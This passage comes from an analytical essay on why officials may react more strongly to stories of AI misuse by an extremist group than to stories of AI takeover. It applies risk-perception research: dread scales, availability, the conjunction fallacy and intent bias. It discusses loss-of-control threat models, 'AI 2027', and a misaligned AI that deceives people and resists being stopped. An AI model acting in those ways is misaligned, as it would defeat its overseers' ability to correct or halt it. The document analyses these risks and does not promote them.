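| Involuntary | Dread | 7 | 7 |
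| Uncontrollable for those exposed | Dread | 6 | 7 |
| Strikes many people at once | Dread | 5 | 7 |
| Dreaded | Dread | 6 | 6 |
| Fatal | Dread | 7 | 5 |
| Delayed | Unknown | 2 | 6 |
| Unknown to those exposed | Unknown | 4 | 6 |
| Unknown to science | Unknown | 2 | 6 |
| New | Unknown | 4 | 7 |
| **Average for dread risk** | | **6.2** | **6.4** |
| **Average for unknown risk** | | **3.0** | **6.25** |

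The research company scores higher on both factors, so it has the higher weighted score for any positive weights. With a weight of 0.8 on dread and 0.2 on the unknown, the takeover story scores 6.4 and the misuse story scores 5.6.

Takeover's lead is less secure than it looks, because most of it comes from unknown risk, which did little to predict riskiness in the original studies. On dread and fatality alone, the two scales that predicted riskiness best, misuse scores 6.5 and takeover 5.5. Misuse scores higher because the Harrow Front kills several hundred people, whereas nobody has to die in the story of the research company. A takeover story that ended in human extinction would score 7 for fatality and tie with misuse. So the theory favours takeover most clearly when the story ends in mass death, and advocates who describe takeover as a gradual loss of influence lose much of that advantage.

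All of these ratings depend on people accepting the hazard as real. The participants in the 1970s might have disagreed about the dangers of nuclear power, but they all knew that reactors existed. An official can agree that an AI takeover would be involuntary, uncontrollable and catastrophic, and still feel no dread because the idea sounds absurd.

As a rough model, suppose an official's worry equals the formula's score multiplied by the official's confidence that the danger is real. The official would then worry less about takeover than misuse if their confidence in the takeover danger was below about 87% of their confidence in the misuse danger (5.56/6.37, before rounding). For example, an official who is 90% sure that misuse is a real danger and 50% sure that takeover is one would have a worry score of 5.0 for misuse and 3.2 for takeover.

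### How people rate the dangers of AI

The German survey allows a rough check because its 71 statements included both kinds of danger. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, put the same statements to 119 academic experts on AI, mostly in Germany. Participants rated how likely each development was, how risky it was for them personally, and how good or bad it would be if it happened. The scales run from −100 to 100, and each cell gives the public's average first and the experts' second.

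| Within ten years, AI ... | Likelihood | Risk | Good or bad if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 68 / 91 | 68 / 78 | −66 / −92 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 / −24 | 57 / 44 | −46 / −51 |
| destroys humanity | −20 / −76 | 42 / 31 | −43 / −81 |

Both groups rated criminal misuse the riskiest of all 71 developments. The public put the destruction of humanity between personal loneliness (40) and the loss of many jobs (49). This ordering is the opposite of what the nine scales suggest, perhaps because people take into account how unlikely they think extinction is.

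The last column is harder to explain that way. Participants had to assume that the development had come true, so its likelihood should not have mattered. But the public still rated the end of humanity as less bad than misuse by criminals. Probably few of them meant it, and many may have been unable to take the statement seriously. They also had little time to think, since the typical participant finished the survey in under ten minutes, which leaves less than eight seconds for each rating. Brauner and colleagues accept that their method captures quick feelings better than considered opinions.

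Another result suggests that people don't simply multiply severity by probability. Across the 71 statements, people rated developments they thought unlikely about as risky as those they expected (the correlation between perceived likelihood and perceived risk was 0.15 for the public and 0.04 for the experts). Doubting that a takeover will happen may therefore be more like refusing to consider the question than estimating a low probability.

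The comparison has other weaknesses. Each participant rated only 15 statements, so about 230 members of the public and 25 experts rated each one. With so few experts, their averages are rough. Criminal misuse includes everyday fraud, which people know from their own inboxes, as well as attacks like the Harrow Front's. The survey shows that people can rate an ordinary danger that has a culprit above an extraordinary danger that has none, but it can't separate the effect of having a culprit from the effect of familiarity.

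An Italian study comes closer to the original method. In *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) had 300 workers, about half of them in information technology, rate seven digital hazards on nine scales of dread and unknown risk. Generative AI was the only hazard that scored high on both, which is where the older research would place nuclear reactors. Yet the workers rated generative AI and browsing the internet as the two least risky hazards, and stolen passwords, stolen identities and malicious software as the riskiest. For each hazard, people who felt more dread also saw more risk, while unknown risk was only weakly related to how risky they rated it.

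This result suggests that AI's strangeness doesn't frighten people by itself, but the wording probably exaggerated the contrast. The researchers described password theft as something cybercriminals do to steal money and data, and generative AI as a tool that creates text, images and videos, so participants were comparing a crime with a product. A description of what a criminal might do with generative AI, or what it might do without anyone's instructions, could well have produced a higher score.

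### What the scales leave out

None of the nine scales measures whether somebody *means* to cause the harm. Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky found a sign that intent matters when they asked people how similar various hazards were. People grouped homicide with terrorism and war, although it scored very differently on the usual scales. If officials sort dangers this way, they may group the Harrow Front with other terrorist groups and think about it as they think about terrorism, whatever its scores for dread or newness. They would have no obvious group for the research company, except perhaps dangers from fiction.

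The scales may also remind people of concerns they would not have had on their own. When Timothy Earle and Michael Lindell asked open questions about hazardous industrial sites, their respondents never mentioned future generations. People had seemed to care about future generations in surveys that included a scale for them. Much of the case against takeover concerns people who are not yet born, and officials may miss this point unless a briefing states it.

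*Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) presents the largest test of the nine scales, the Basel Risk Norms. The norms are built from ratings of 1,004 possible sources of risk, including artificial intelligence. The AI ratings are of little use for judging opinion today, because the researchers finished collecting them in October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Across all the sources, the nine scales predicted about 82% of the variation in average riskiness, which is impressive for such an old method. But the division into two factors held only partly. One factor close to dread accounted for most of the variation, and some of the scales about newness and knowledge belonged with it at least as much as with the second factor.

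Hussain and colleagues also tried a statistical model based on the words people associate with each hazard. Adding it to the nine scales raised the share of variation they could predict to 91%. The associations seem to capture feelings and familiarity that the scales miss. They presumably matter for a phrase like "AI takeover", which brings films to mind. But the Basel list consists of single words and two-word phrases, whereas officials mostly hear about AI dangers as arguments or stories.

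### Averages and individuals

The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected that averaging people's ratings makes the psychometric model look much better than it is. The model predicts how a group's average rating differs from one hazard to the next, but it is far worse at predicting what a particular person thinks.

Averaging people's ratings can make dread appear to explain much more than it does for individuals. Suppose each person's rating of a hazard is the sum of a shared level of dread and a personal quirk, and that the quirks have nine times the variance of the dread. Dread then explains only 10% of the variation in individual ratings. When researchers average the ratings of 95 people, the quirks largely cancel out and dread explains 91% of the variation in the averages, even though no individual's ratings have changed.

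Slovic and his colleagues had noticed the problem early and checked their own data for it. Across hazards, the correlation between dread and perceived risk was 0.68. They then took one hazard at a time and asked whether the people who dreaded it more also thought it riskier. Among the same 95 lay people, the average correlation was only 0.19, with 0.24 for nuclear power and 0.07 for bicycles. Dread therefore explained about 46% of the variation in perceived risk between hazards, but only about 4% of the variation between people judging the same hazard.

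They called this modest support for applying the theory to individuals, which seems fair, and gave reasons to expect low numbers. People rate carelessly and use scales differently, and averaging removes both kinds of error. Agreement also hides real effects. If everybody dreads nuclear power equally, dread can't explain why some people think it riskier than others do, even if it is why they all think it risky. Gerald Gardner and colleagues avoided this problem by surveying 367 people likely to disagree about nuclear power, from members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, to nuclear engineers. They found many of the same relationships between individuals that the earlier studies had found between hazards.

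How much the objection matters depends on what we want to know about officials. The claim that they respond more readily to misuse than to takeover compares average reactions to two dangers, and the model handles such comparisons well. But it is close to useless for working out what one sceptical senator thinks, which is what someone about to meet that senator needs to know.

Slovic and his colleagues also suggested a better experiment, in which each person judges a full set of invented hazards, much like the 64 versions of the AI stories. Researchers could then work out how much weight that person gives each feature.

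## Why do examples and detailed stories make a danger seem more likely?

The nine scales describe what a danger is like, but they don't measure how easily people can think of an example. Under the availability heuristic, a danger seems more likely when examples come readily to mind. This should make misuse seem more likely to officials, who can remember real extremists, hackers and epidemics. Detail can also make a danger seem more likely, even though every added detail makes a story less likely to come true. Advocates can tell detailed stories about AI takeover too, and "AI 2027" is one such scenario.

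### Judging by what comes to mind

The heuristic is usually sensible, as Tversky and Kahneman point out in *Availability* (1973), because people remember common things more easily than rare ones. It goes wrong when something is easy to remember for some reason other than being common.

In one experiment, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter, but 105 participants said most of them were more common as the first. Words that start with K, like "kitchen", are easier to recall than words with K as the third letter, like "ask". In another experiment, participants heard a list of 39 names, such as 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men. When asked whether the list contained more men or more women, 80 out of 99 people wrongly chose the sex with the more famous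 names.

Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge how likely an unprecedented event is by trying to construct a story that leads from the present to the event. If they can't think of a plausible one, the event seems impossible or very unlikely, while a single compelling story can make it seem probable. Tversky and Kahneman thought that a film about an accidental nuclear war could raise a viewer's estimate of the chance of one, but they offered this as an everyday observation and did not test it.

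An official who can't imagine how software could take over a government may therefore conclude that it couldn't. This inference can be reasonable for someone who knows the subject well, such as a locksmith who can't think of a way into a safe, but it is much weaker when the official has never worked with AI systems.

Past cases can also limit how large a disaster people imagine. The geographer Robert Kates found that people managing land on flood plains seemed to treat the floods they had recently experienced as an upper limit on the losses worth worrying about. An official who thinks this way may accept that criminals use AI to steal money but struggle to take a much larger harm seriously, whether it is an engineered epidemic or an AI takeover.

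### Misjudging causes of death

*Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985) summarises the best-known evidence about real dangers, a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues. The researchers told participants that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year, then asked them to estimate the annual deaths from 40 other causes. Participants generally gave higher estimates for causes that killed more people, but they overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones.

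They also thought accidents killed as many people as diseases, although diseases killed about 15 times as many. They thought homicide killed more people than diabetes or stomach cancer, but it killed fewer than either.

The general tendency to overestimate rare causes is weak evidence for the availability heuristic, because people who were unsure might have kept their guesses close to the 50,000 they had been given. Better evidence is that, relative to this general pattern, participants gave especially high estimates for dramatic causes, such as fires, natural disasters and homicides, and especially low ones for quiet causes that kill one person at a time, such as strokes and emphysema.

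In a follow-up, people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 10,000 to 1, they were wrong about 10% of the time. Easily remembered examples may therefore make people overconfident as well as wrong.

People also overlook what a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed participants a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and asked how complete it was. People who saw a version missing half the causes rated it about as complete as others rated the full version. Professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, were nearly as insensitive to the missing causes. A briefing on AI that covered only hackers and terrorists might similarly seem complete to an official, and even to an expert.

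### The price of a vivid danger

In 1993, Eric Johnson and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for $100,000 of life insurance on a flight to London. *Rediscovering Risk* (Johnson, 2004) reports that the mean bid was $14.12 for a policy that covered only terrorism and $12.13 for one that covered death from any cause. The second policy covers everything the first does and more, so it can't be worth less. People apparently found it easier to imagine a terrorist attack than to think of everything that "any cause" includes.

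Terrorism is vivid but also has a human culprit, so we can't tell from this result alone which feature raised the bids. But the same researchers found a larger effect when they named causes without a culprit. People offered an average of $89.10 for insurance against a hospital stay caused by disease and $69.55 for one caused by an accident, but only $41.53 for insurance against a hospital stay for any reason. These were hypothetical purchases, and someone comparing the policies side by side would presumably notice that the last one covers more. Officials rarely get such a comparison, because they hear from one set of advocates at a time.

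Professionals can also neglect a danger until a large enough example occurs. *Terrorism Losses and All Perils Insurance* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2012) reports that before September 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in their commercial policies at almost no extra charge. The 11 September attacks cost insurers and the companies that insure them about $40 billion. Many insurers then excluded terrorism from their policies or charged very high prices to cover it.

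Some of this reaction was reasonable, because the attacks showed that terrorists could damage many insured properties at once. The earlier neglect is harder to defend. A bomb at the World Trade Center in 1993 had killed six people and caused $725 million of insured damage, but insurers still did not treat terrorism as a credible threat in the United States. Kunreuther and Pauly suggest that insurers ignore a danger altogether while its probability seems below some threshold. If officials do the same, the extremist plots that have already involved chatbots may change their minds less than one successful attack would.

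### Why a longer story can seem more likely

If two things both happen, then each of them happens. The probability of both therefore can't be higher than the probability of either one:

*P(A and B) ≤ P(B)*

The *conjunction fallacy* is the mistake of judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested for it with 115 participants, mostly professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two superpowers would suspend relations.

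The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion followed by the suspension. The longer story seemed more than three times as likely, although it described only one way relations could break down. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break. They may have started from how likely a break would be *if* the Soviet Union invaded, and then allowed too little for the chance that it wouldn't.

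A motive can also make a crime seem more likely. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked several things the police might conclude. When one option was that he had killed an employee, 23% thought this more likely than that he was a drug addict. When the option was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did. The Harrow Front's manifesto similarly makes the attack in the misuse story easier to understand, whether or not it also makes the harm seem worse.

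Perhaps people take the word "probable" to mean something like "plausible as a story". To check this, Tversky and Kahneman used a bet that didn't mention probability. Participants would win $25 if the sequence they chose came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, which looked more typical of a mostly green die. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, but 65% of the 125 people who played for real money chose the longer one.

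Another objection is that the added detail may have improved the forecasters' estimates. Nobody in Istanbul saw both questions, so no forecaster contradicted themselves. Those who were asked only about the suspension may not have thought of Poland, while those who read about an invasion may have realised that it was a serious possibility. If so, the mistake was the 0.14% estimate, which was too low.

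This can't explain every result. In a survey about men's health, students estimated both the share of men who had had a heart attack and the share who were over 55 and had had one, and 65% gave a higher figure for the second, although the second group is part of the first. But the objection matters for AI, because a detailed story might mislead officials or might draw their attention to something they had wrongly ignored. To tell which, we would need some idea of how likely the danger is.

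When the question instead asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, the share of students making the error fell sharply, to 25%. Someone briefing officials could likewise ask them to imagine 10,000 years like the next one and say how many would include a given attack.

### The arithmetic of the bioweapon story

The probability of a whole story is the probability of its first step, multiplied by the probability of the second given the first, and so on. The table applies this to the Harrow Front's attack, with numbers invented for illustration.

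| Each step, given all the steps above it | Probability of the step | Probability of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| An extremist group attempts a biological attack next year | 20% | 20% |
| It uses a commercial chatbot to plan the attack | 80% | 16% |
| The chatbot gives it the help it needs | 30% | 4.8% |
| It obtains a usable disease | 10% | 0.48% |
| The police fail to stop it | 50% | 0.24% |
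| The attack kills several hundred people | 20% | 0.048% |
| The target is a railway station | 20% | 0.0096% |
| The attack takes place in spring | 25% | 0.0024% |

After six steps the probability is about 1 in 2,100. Adding the railway station and the season reduces it to about 1 in 42,000, but also turns an abstract account of a biological attack into something an official can picture. No added detail can raise the probability, because each one multiplies it by at most 1.

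The last two rows matter very little for policy. An official deciding whether to require safeguards on chatbots should care as much about attacks in airports in autumn as about attacks in railway stations in spring, so the relevant figure is much closer to 0.048% than to 0.0024%. Even 0.048% leaves out larger and smaller attacks, and some measures, such as checks on people who buy genetic material, would also help against attackers who don't use a chatbot. The total probability of all these attacks could be many times higher than that of any single story.

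Multiplying the chances of each step can also make a danger look too small. A group that has already obtained a usable disease is probably more capable than most extremist groups, and so more likely to escape the police. Using the average group's chance of escape would therefore make the overall estimate too low. A sceptic could make almost any danger seem negligible by dividing it into twenty steps and estimating each one without regard to the others.

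Counting steps is too simple a way to make the comparison with takeover. Tversky and Kahneman warn that thinking in stories makes an outcome that comes from a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. A five-step plan in which each step is 83% likely to work succeeds about 39% of the time (0.83⁵). Suppose that control of an AI system depends on fifty safeguards, each with an independent 1% chance of failing, and that one failure is enough to lose control. The chance of losing control is also about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), but the plan makes a good story, while the failure of any particular safeguard sounds far-fetched.

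Misuse stories are usually about somebody carrying out a plan, while accounts of losing control are usually about safeguards failing. This difference may make misuse more persuasive for reasons unrelated to its probability. The example exaggerates the point, since developers would usually notice a single failure and recover, and a takeover would need many more things to go wrong. But a detailed account of one takeover has to leave out most of the ways one could happen.

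### How repetition spreads a belief

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran extended the idea of availability from individuals to whole societies in a 1999 article, *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*. In an *availability cascade*, people express a belief about a danger, and others hear it more often, find it more plausible, and repeat it. Some people join in because they know little about the danger and take other people's concern as evidence. Others have doubts but keep quiet because they don't want to seem ignorant or callous. Politicians have a strong reason to hide their doubts, since voters may punish them for seeming not to care about a danger.

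One of Kuran and Sunstein's examples is Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples. In 1989, a television programme publicised an environmental group's warning that Alar could give children cancer. Shoppers stopped buying apples and the manufacturer soon withdrew Alar from use on food, although the evidence of danger was much weaker than the alarm suggested.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain AI danger is serious, and then hears warnings about it from five people. Each warning is twice as likely if the danger is serious as if it isn't. If the five people reached their views independently, the official should raise the estimate to 78%. If four of them were repeating the fifth, the estimate should rise to only 18%, and an official who treats the warnings as independent will be far too worried.

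The bioweapons story shows some signs of a cascade. Company heads, biosecurity experts and Bill Gates have repeated it to Congress, and Gates's letter relied partly on cases that Anthropic had published, so a legislator who heard from both Gates and Anthropic would have heard some of the same evidence twice. But people also repeat true warnings. A better sign of a cascade is concern that keeps growing without new evidence, and there has been new evidence about misuse. Warnings of takeover could spread in the same way, and campaigners who brief one legislator after another presumably hope they will.

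### "AI 2027" and the detailed takeover story

If people dismiss what they can't picture, detail should help accounts of takeover even more than accounts of misuse, because takeover has no precedent to help people picture it. The best-known attempt to supply that detail is "AI 2027", which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. It is set at an invented American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems do more and more of its research. China steals one of the models. In 2027, the company's researchers find signs that their newest system is misaligned, somebody leaks their warning, and a small committee has to decide whether to carry on. In one ending, the company races ahead, and AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, it slows down and builds systems that people can control.

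The scenario has most of the details that the story of the research company lacks, including dates, rival governments and a decision that determines the outcome. It also has foreign spies and a biological weapon, which are familiar from stories of misuse. An official who finds it persuasive may be responding to the detail or to China.

US Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read a detailed account of AI takeover and worried about such things. When Douthat asked whether the government might pause AI development if it became too dangerous, Vance said he did not know, partly because China might not pause as well. His answer was about a human rival, and there is no public evidence that the account changed his view of what to do. Little is known about its effect on other officials, and nobody appears to have compared its effect with that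 of a vaguer account of the same danger.

Critics say that so much detail lends the forecast a precision it doesn't deserve. In June 2025, a blogger who writes as titotal examined the model behind the scenario's dates, which projects the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. In one version, each doubling of that length takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, then all the doublings that follow, however many there are, fit into a limited period:

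*T + 0.9T + 0.81T + ... = 10T*

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the length of tasks the AI systems can complete becomes infinite within 45 months, whether they start with tasks that take a person an hour or a few seconds. The date therefore depends largely on the assumed shape of the curve, which isn't clear from the story's month-by-month narrative.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model, but defended the attempt to forecast. He and his co-authors had said in the scenario that predicting the course of superhuman AI was an impossible task but still worth trying, just as the US military finds it useful to play out a war over Taiwan. They described 2027 as roughly the most likely single year, and most of them expected the key advances to come later. Even the most likely year can be unlikely. If it has a 15% chance and no other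 year has more, there is an 85% chance that the events happen in some other year or not at all.

This is a good defence of writing the scenario, but a weaker one of using it to persuade. Tversky and Kahneman similarly wrote that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible, but can be highly misleading as the main way to judge its probability. An official who had never seen how a takeover could happen would learn something from "AI 2027", but would repeat the forecasters' mistake about Poland if they came away expecting a takeover in that particular way.

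A precise date is also risky for advocates. If 2027 ends without the events in the scenario, some officials may decide that the warnings about takeover were wrong, even though one scenario not happening by its date would be weak evidence against other takeover scenarios.

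## Does harm seem worse when a person intended it?

In most experiments that test this, people judge the same damage to be greater when somebody caused it on purpose. This should make misuse stories more persuasive than takeover stories, because they involve a person who intends harm. But the experiments mostly concern money, electric shocks and crimes, and very few involved officials or AI. It is also unclear whether people would respond to an AI system that causes harm as they do to a person who intends it.

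### The same damage, with and without intent

*Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (2013), by the psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske, reports the best-known experiments on this question. In one, 80 people read about a chief executive whose poor investment cost employees part of their pay. Some were told it was a mistake, and others that the executive had done it deliberately so that employees would work harder for future profits. The employees lost the same amount either way, but those who read that it was deliberate rated the harm 39% higher, according to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*.

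Ratings like these are hard to interpret, because an employer's contempt may hurt employees more than an employer's mistake. Another experiment avoided this problem by asking 55 participants to estimate a total cost. They read about a town that had run short of water, then saw the resulting costs, such as $80 for medical supplies and $600 for crops, flash past on a screen. The costs totaled $2,862. When nobody had meant any harm, participants estimated $2,753 on average, 4% too low. When a man had diverted the river on purpose, they estimated an average of $5,120, 79% too high.

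*Intent to Harm*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that people still exaggerated the harm when they could earn money for accuracy. They also did so when they could say separately how much the man should pay as punishment. Without that option, they might have inflated their estimates just to punish him.

The two accounts differ on the version of the story without intent. Scientific American describes a man who diverted the river by accident, while the Association for Psychological Science, which publishes the journal, describes a drought. If it was a drought, some of the exaggeration could have come from having a person to blame rather than from that person's intent. Either effect would favor the Harrow Front's story over the research company's.

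Ames and Fiske think that people want to blame the wrongdoer and exaggerate the harm to build a case. In their data, the wish to blame statistically accounted for the whole effect of intent. This doesn't establish that the wish caused the exaggeration, because the researchers varied the intent but only measured the wish to blame. Something else, such as anger, could have produced both. Researchers had also tended to infer the wish to blame from other answers. In *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*, Ames and Fiske later developed more direct measures, borrowing methods from research on animals.

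Good intentions may also make harm seem less serious. *The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation* reports that Black and White participants rated the harm of cultural appropriation at 2.32 on average when the person responsible meant well, 2.99 when no intention was stated and 4.49 when the person meant badly. Harm of this kind depends partly on what an act means, so intent could properly affect it. But if the pattern holds more widely, the research company's story is at a disadvantage both because it has no villain and because most of the people in it mean well.

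Professional experience doesn't seem to remove the effect. In *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* (2020), Baez, Patiño-Sáenz and colleagues had 45 criminal judges, 60 criminal lawyers and 64 people without a law degree read short stories about one person harming another. Half the stories described accidents and half described deliberate acts, with an equivalent range of injuries. All three groups rated the deliberate harms as more severe.

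The judges and lawyers rated deliberate harm about as severe as the other participants did, but rated accidental harm as less severe. The gap between the two ratings was therefore wider among the experts. Baez and colleagues take these results as a sign that expertise weakens bias, but if the bias consists of letting intent affect an estimate of damage, the experts showed more of it.

Some participants read gruesome descriptions of the injuries and others read plain ones. The gruesome ones made people without legal training judge the acts as morally worse, but made no detectable difference to the judges or lawyers. So professionals may learn to resist lurid language and still respond strongly to intent. But criminal judges don't write AI policy, and they may be unusually sensitive to intent because they think about it every day. A regulator who spends the day reading accident reports might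 respond differently.

### Does intended pain hurt more?

*The Sting of Intentional Pain* (Gray and Wegner, 2008) studied what victims feel. Each participant met a partner, who secretly worked for the researchers, and then sat in a separate room. A computer showed two tasks, and the partner supposedly chose which one the participant would do. In some trials the choice was between judging the pitch of tones and rating the discomfort of an electric shock.

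In the intentional condition, the partner chose the shock. In the unintentional condition, the partner chose the tones, but a computer swapped the choices, so the participant still got a shock. The participant knew about the swap and knew that the partner did not. The researchers had set the voltage for each participant beforehand so that the shock was very uncomfortable.

On a seven-point scale, the 43 participants rated the intended shocks 3.62 on average and the unintended ones 3.00. This difference is fairly large, about 0.7 standard deviations, but the sample was small and the p-value of 0.03 was not far below the usual 0.05 threshold. The unintended shocks also hurt less as the session went on, while the intended ones kept hurting about as much.

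Later studies have given mixed results. In *Model-based representational similarity analysis of blood-oxygen-level-dependent fMRI captures threat learning* (Undeger, Visser and colleagues, 2021), two partners gave shocks to 26 people in a brain scanner. Participants believed that one partner was doing it knowingly and the other was not. They rated the knowing partner's shocks as more uncomfortable, as participants in an earlier study by the group had. But the difference was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for how much each participant doubted the set-up.

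*Social redistribution of pain and money* (Story, Vlaev and colleagues, 2015) used real partners, who divided 24 shocks between themselves and someone else. For the 25 recipients, six shocks hurt less when the partner had chosen to take the other 18 than when chance had produced the same split. Getting 18 shocks from a selfish partner hurt no more than getting 18 by chance. This result only partly conflicts with Gray and Wegner, because the partners were selfish at worst, not malicious. The pain of 18 shocks may also have been close to the maximum, leaving little room for intent to increase it.

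Even if Gray and Wegner are right that a shock hurts more when it is deliberate, their participants weren't making a mistake. Pain is the harm in their experiment, so a shock that hurts more does more harm. The town's bills, by contrast, add up to the same total whatever the man intended.

Real attacks probably involve both effects. In discussing violence against health workers, *When Patients Are Assailants* raises the possibility that intent adds dread and other non-financial harm to the same physical injury. If it does, the figures economists use to value accidental injuries would be too low for assaults. The Harrow Front's attack could similarly do more harm than a laboratory leak that killed the same number of commuters, because the survivors would have to live with knowing that somebody had wanted to kill them.

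### Singling out a culprit

People give more generously to a specific victim than to "statistical" victims whom nobody has identified yet. In *The Devil You Know* (2005), Small and Loewenstein found that people also punish a specific wrongdoer more harshly than one who has not yet been identified. Their participants played a game in which some players acted selfishly and others could then punish them. Some punishers made their decision after a selfish player had been drawn, whom they knew only by a number, and others made it before the draw.

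People learned nothing about the player from the number, but they punished the identified player more harshly. Their reported anger accounted for the difference. Small and Loewenstein suggest that people feel any emotion, including sympathy, more strongly towards a specific target.

Calling the group in the misuse story "the Harrow Front" should therefore make an official angrier than calling it "an extremist group", even if the name adds no information. But every participant was dealing with a wrongdoer, so the experiment can't show what happens when there isn't one. It also measured punishment, and an official could want longer prison sentences for the Harrow Front without thinking that a biological attack was any more likely.

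The effect may also be weaker when officials write laws than when they apply them. In *Law and Identifiability*, Lewinsohn-Zamir, Ritov and Kogut (2017) report two experiments and argue that the effect matters for choices such as whether to write a precise rule or a broad standard. Someone writing a precise rule in advance usually has no particular offender in mind, while a judge applying a broad standard has the defendant in court. A briefing about the Harrow Front gives legislators a specific offender to be angry with, although the safeguards they are considering would apply to everyone who uses a chatbot.

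### The Goldstein effect and the missing enemy

Sunstein (2007), in *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change*, tried to explain why Americans supported major steps against terrorism but were relatively indifferent to climate change. Part of the explanation is that the public becomes more concerned about a threat when it has a definite human face. Sunstein calls this the *Goldstein effect*, after Emmanuel Goldstein, the enemy of the state whose face citizens gather to hate in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Osama bin Laden gave terrorism a face, but climate change comes from the ordinary activities of billions of people, including those who worry about it.

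Like the two AI stories, terrorism and climate change differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of an enemy. Sunstein also mentions the availability heuristic, neglect of probability, outrage and short-sightedness. He thought Americans would accept significant steps on climate change if the cost seemed low enough, or if new information, perhaps from a striking incident, showed that they would benefit fairly soon. Neither condition requires an enemy, so on this account an enemy makes the public easier to mobilise but is not essential.

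In a 2006 newspaper essay, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert made the bolder argument that the human brain evolved to respond to threats that are intentional, immoral, immediate and sudden, and that global warming is none of these. As an example, he pointed out that people worried more about anthrax, which was the work of an enemy but killed almost nobody, than about influenza, which killed hundreds of thousands of people a year. The research company's story lacks all four of these features, so if Gilbert is right, officials would hardly react to it.

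Gilbert did not test his evolutionary explanation, and the anthrax example could also be explained by the fact that most people have had influenza and recovered. Many dangers with no enemy also alarm people, such as nuclear power in the surveys of the 1970s and military AI that acts too fast for human commanders. Intent may help a danger get attention, but people can also worry about harm that nobody intends.

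William Burns and Paul Slovic compared attacks and accidents more directly by asking people how they would respond to imagined disasters in an American city. People saw more risk when the cause was terrorism than when it was an accident. In his essay *The Path Well Taken* (Cato Unbound, 2009), Burns cites an estimate that fear after the attacks of September 2001 reduced demand for air travel by as much as 30%. Almost half of Americans polled in 2001 strongly agreed that the government must stop terrorism even if this intruded on some people's rights and privacy. By 2003, the share had fallen to 30%.

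The polls suggest that fear of a human enemy fades, unlike the pain of Gray and Wegner's intended shocks. But the polls don't show how much of the original fear was due to intent, because there was no accident of the same size to compare it with. The imagined disasters allow a fairer comparison, but an attack, unlike an accident, also means that somebody is trying to kill people and may still be free.

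### Can an AI system be the culprit?

Experiments with simpler machines suggest that people are reluctant to see bad motives in software. They may therefore hesitate to see a misaligned AI system as a villain, even though it has an aim, may deceive people, and may resist attempts to stop it.

In eight studies published in 2023, Yochanan Bigman and colleagues asked people about hiring decisions that discriminated against women. People were less outraged when an algorithm had made the decisions than when a person had, because they were less inclined to think the algorithm was prejudiced. They were also less likely to hold the company legally liable. The discrimination was the same in both cases, so the studies come close to testing how people's reactions change when software replaces a human culprit.

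The result may depend on the kind of harm. For the 2021 book *How Humans Judge Machines*, César Hidalgo and colleagues asked thousands of Americans to judge the actions of a person or a machine in dozens of scenarios. Participants tended to judge people by their intentions and machines by the results, and they were often harsher on machines when an accident caused physical injury. An AI system that killed several hundred commuters might therefore provoke a very strong reaction even if nobody thought it was malicious.

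When a person and a machine are both at fault, people may put most of the blame on the person. Edmond Awad and colleagues found in 2020 that when a driver and a machine shared control of a car and both made mistakes that led to a crash, people blamed the driver more. Officials who hear about the research company may similarly blame its managers, as US senators blamed OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion. The takeover story would then have a human culprit, but a careless one, and Ames and Fiske's results suggest that damage seems smaller when it is caused by carelessness than by malice.

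Advocates might hope to make an AI system seem more like a villain by describing it in human terms. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such language changes what people believe. They recruited 900 US participants between January and May 2026 and analysed responses from the 815 who passed a reading test. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles.

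Some participants read that nobody fully understands how large language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Other participants read one of two versions of a text about the systems that recommend films and products. Participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by their responsibility for a harm. They also rated how far they agreed with statements about losing control, for example that people may become unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI systems.

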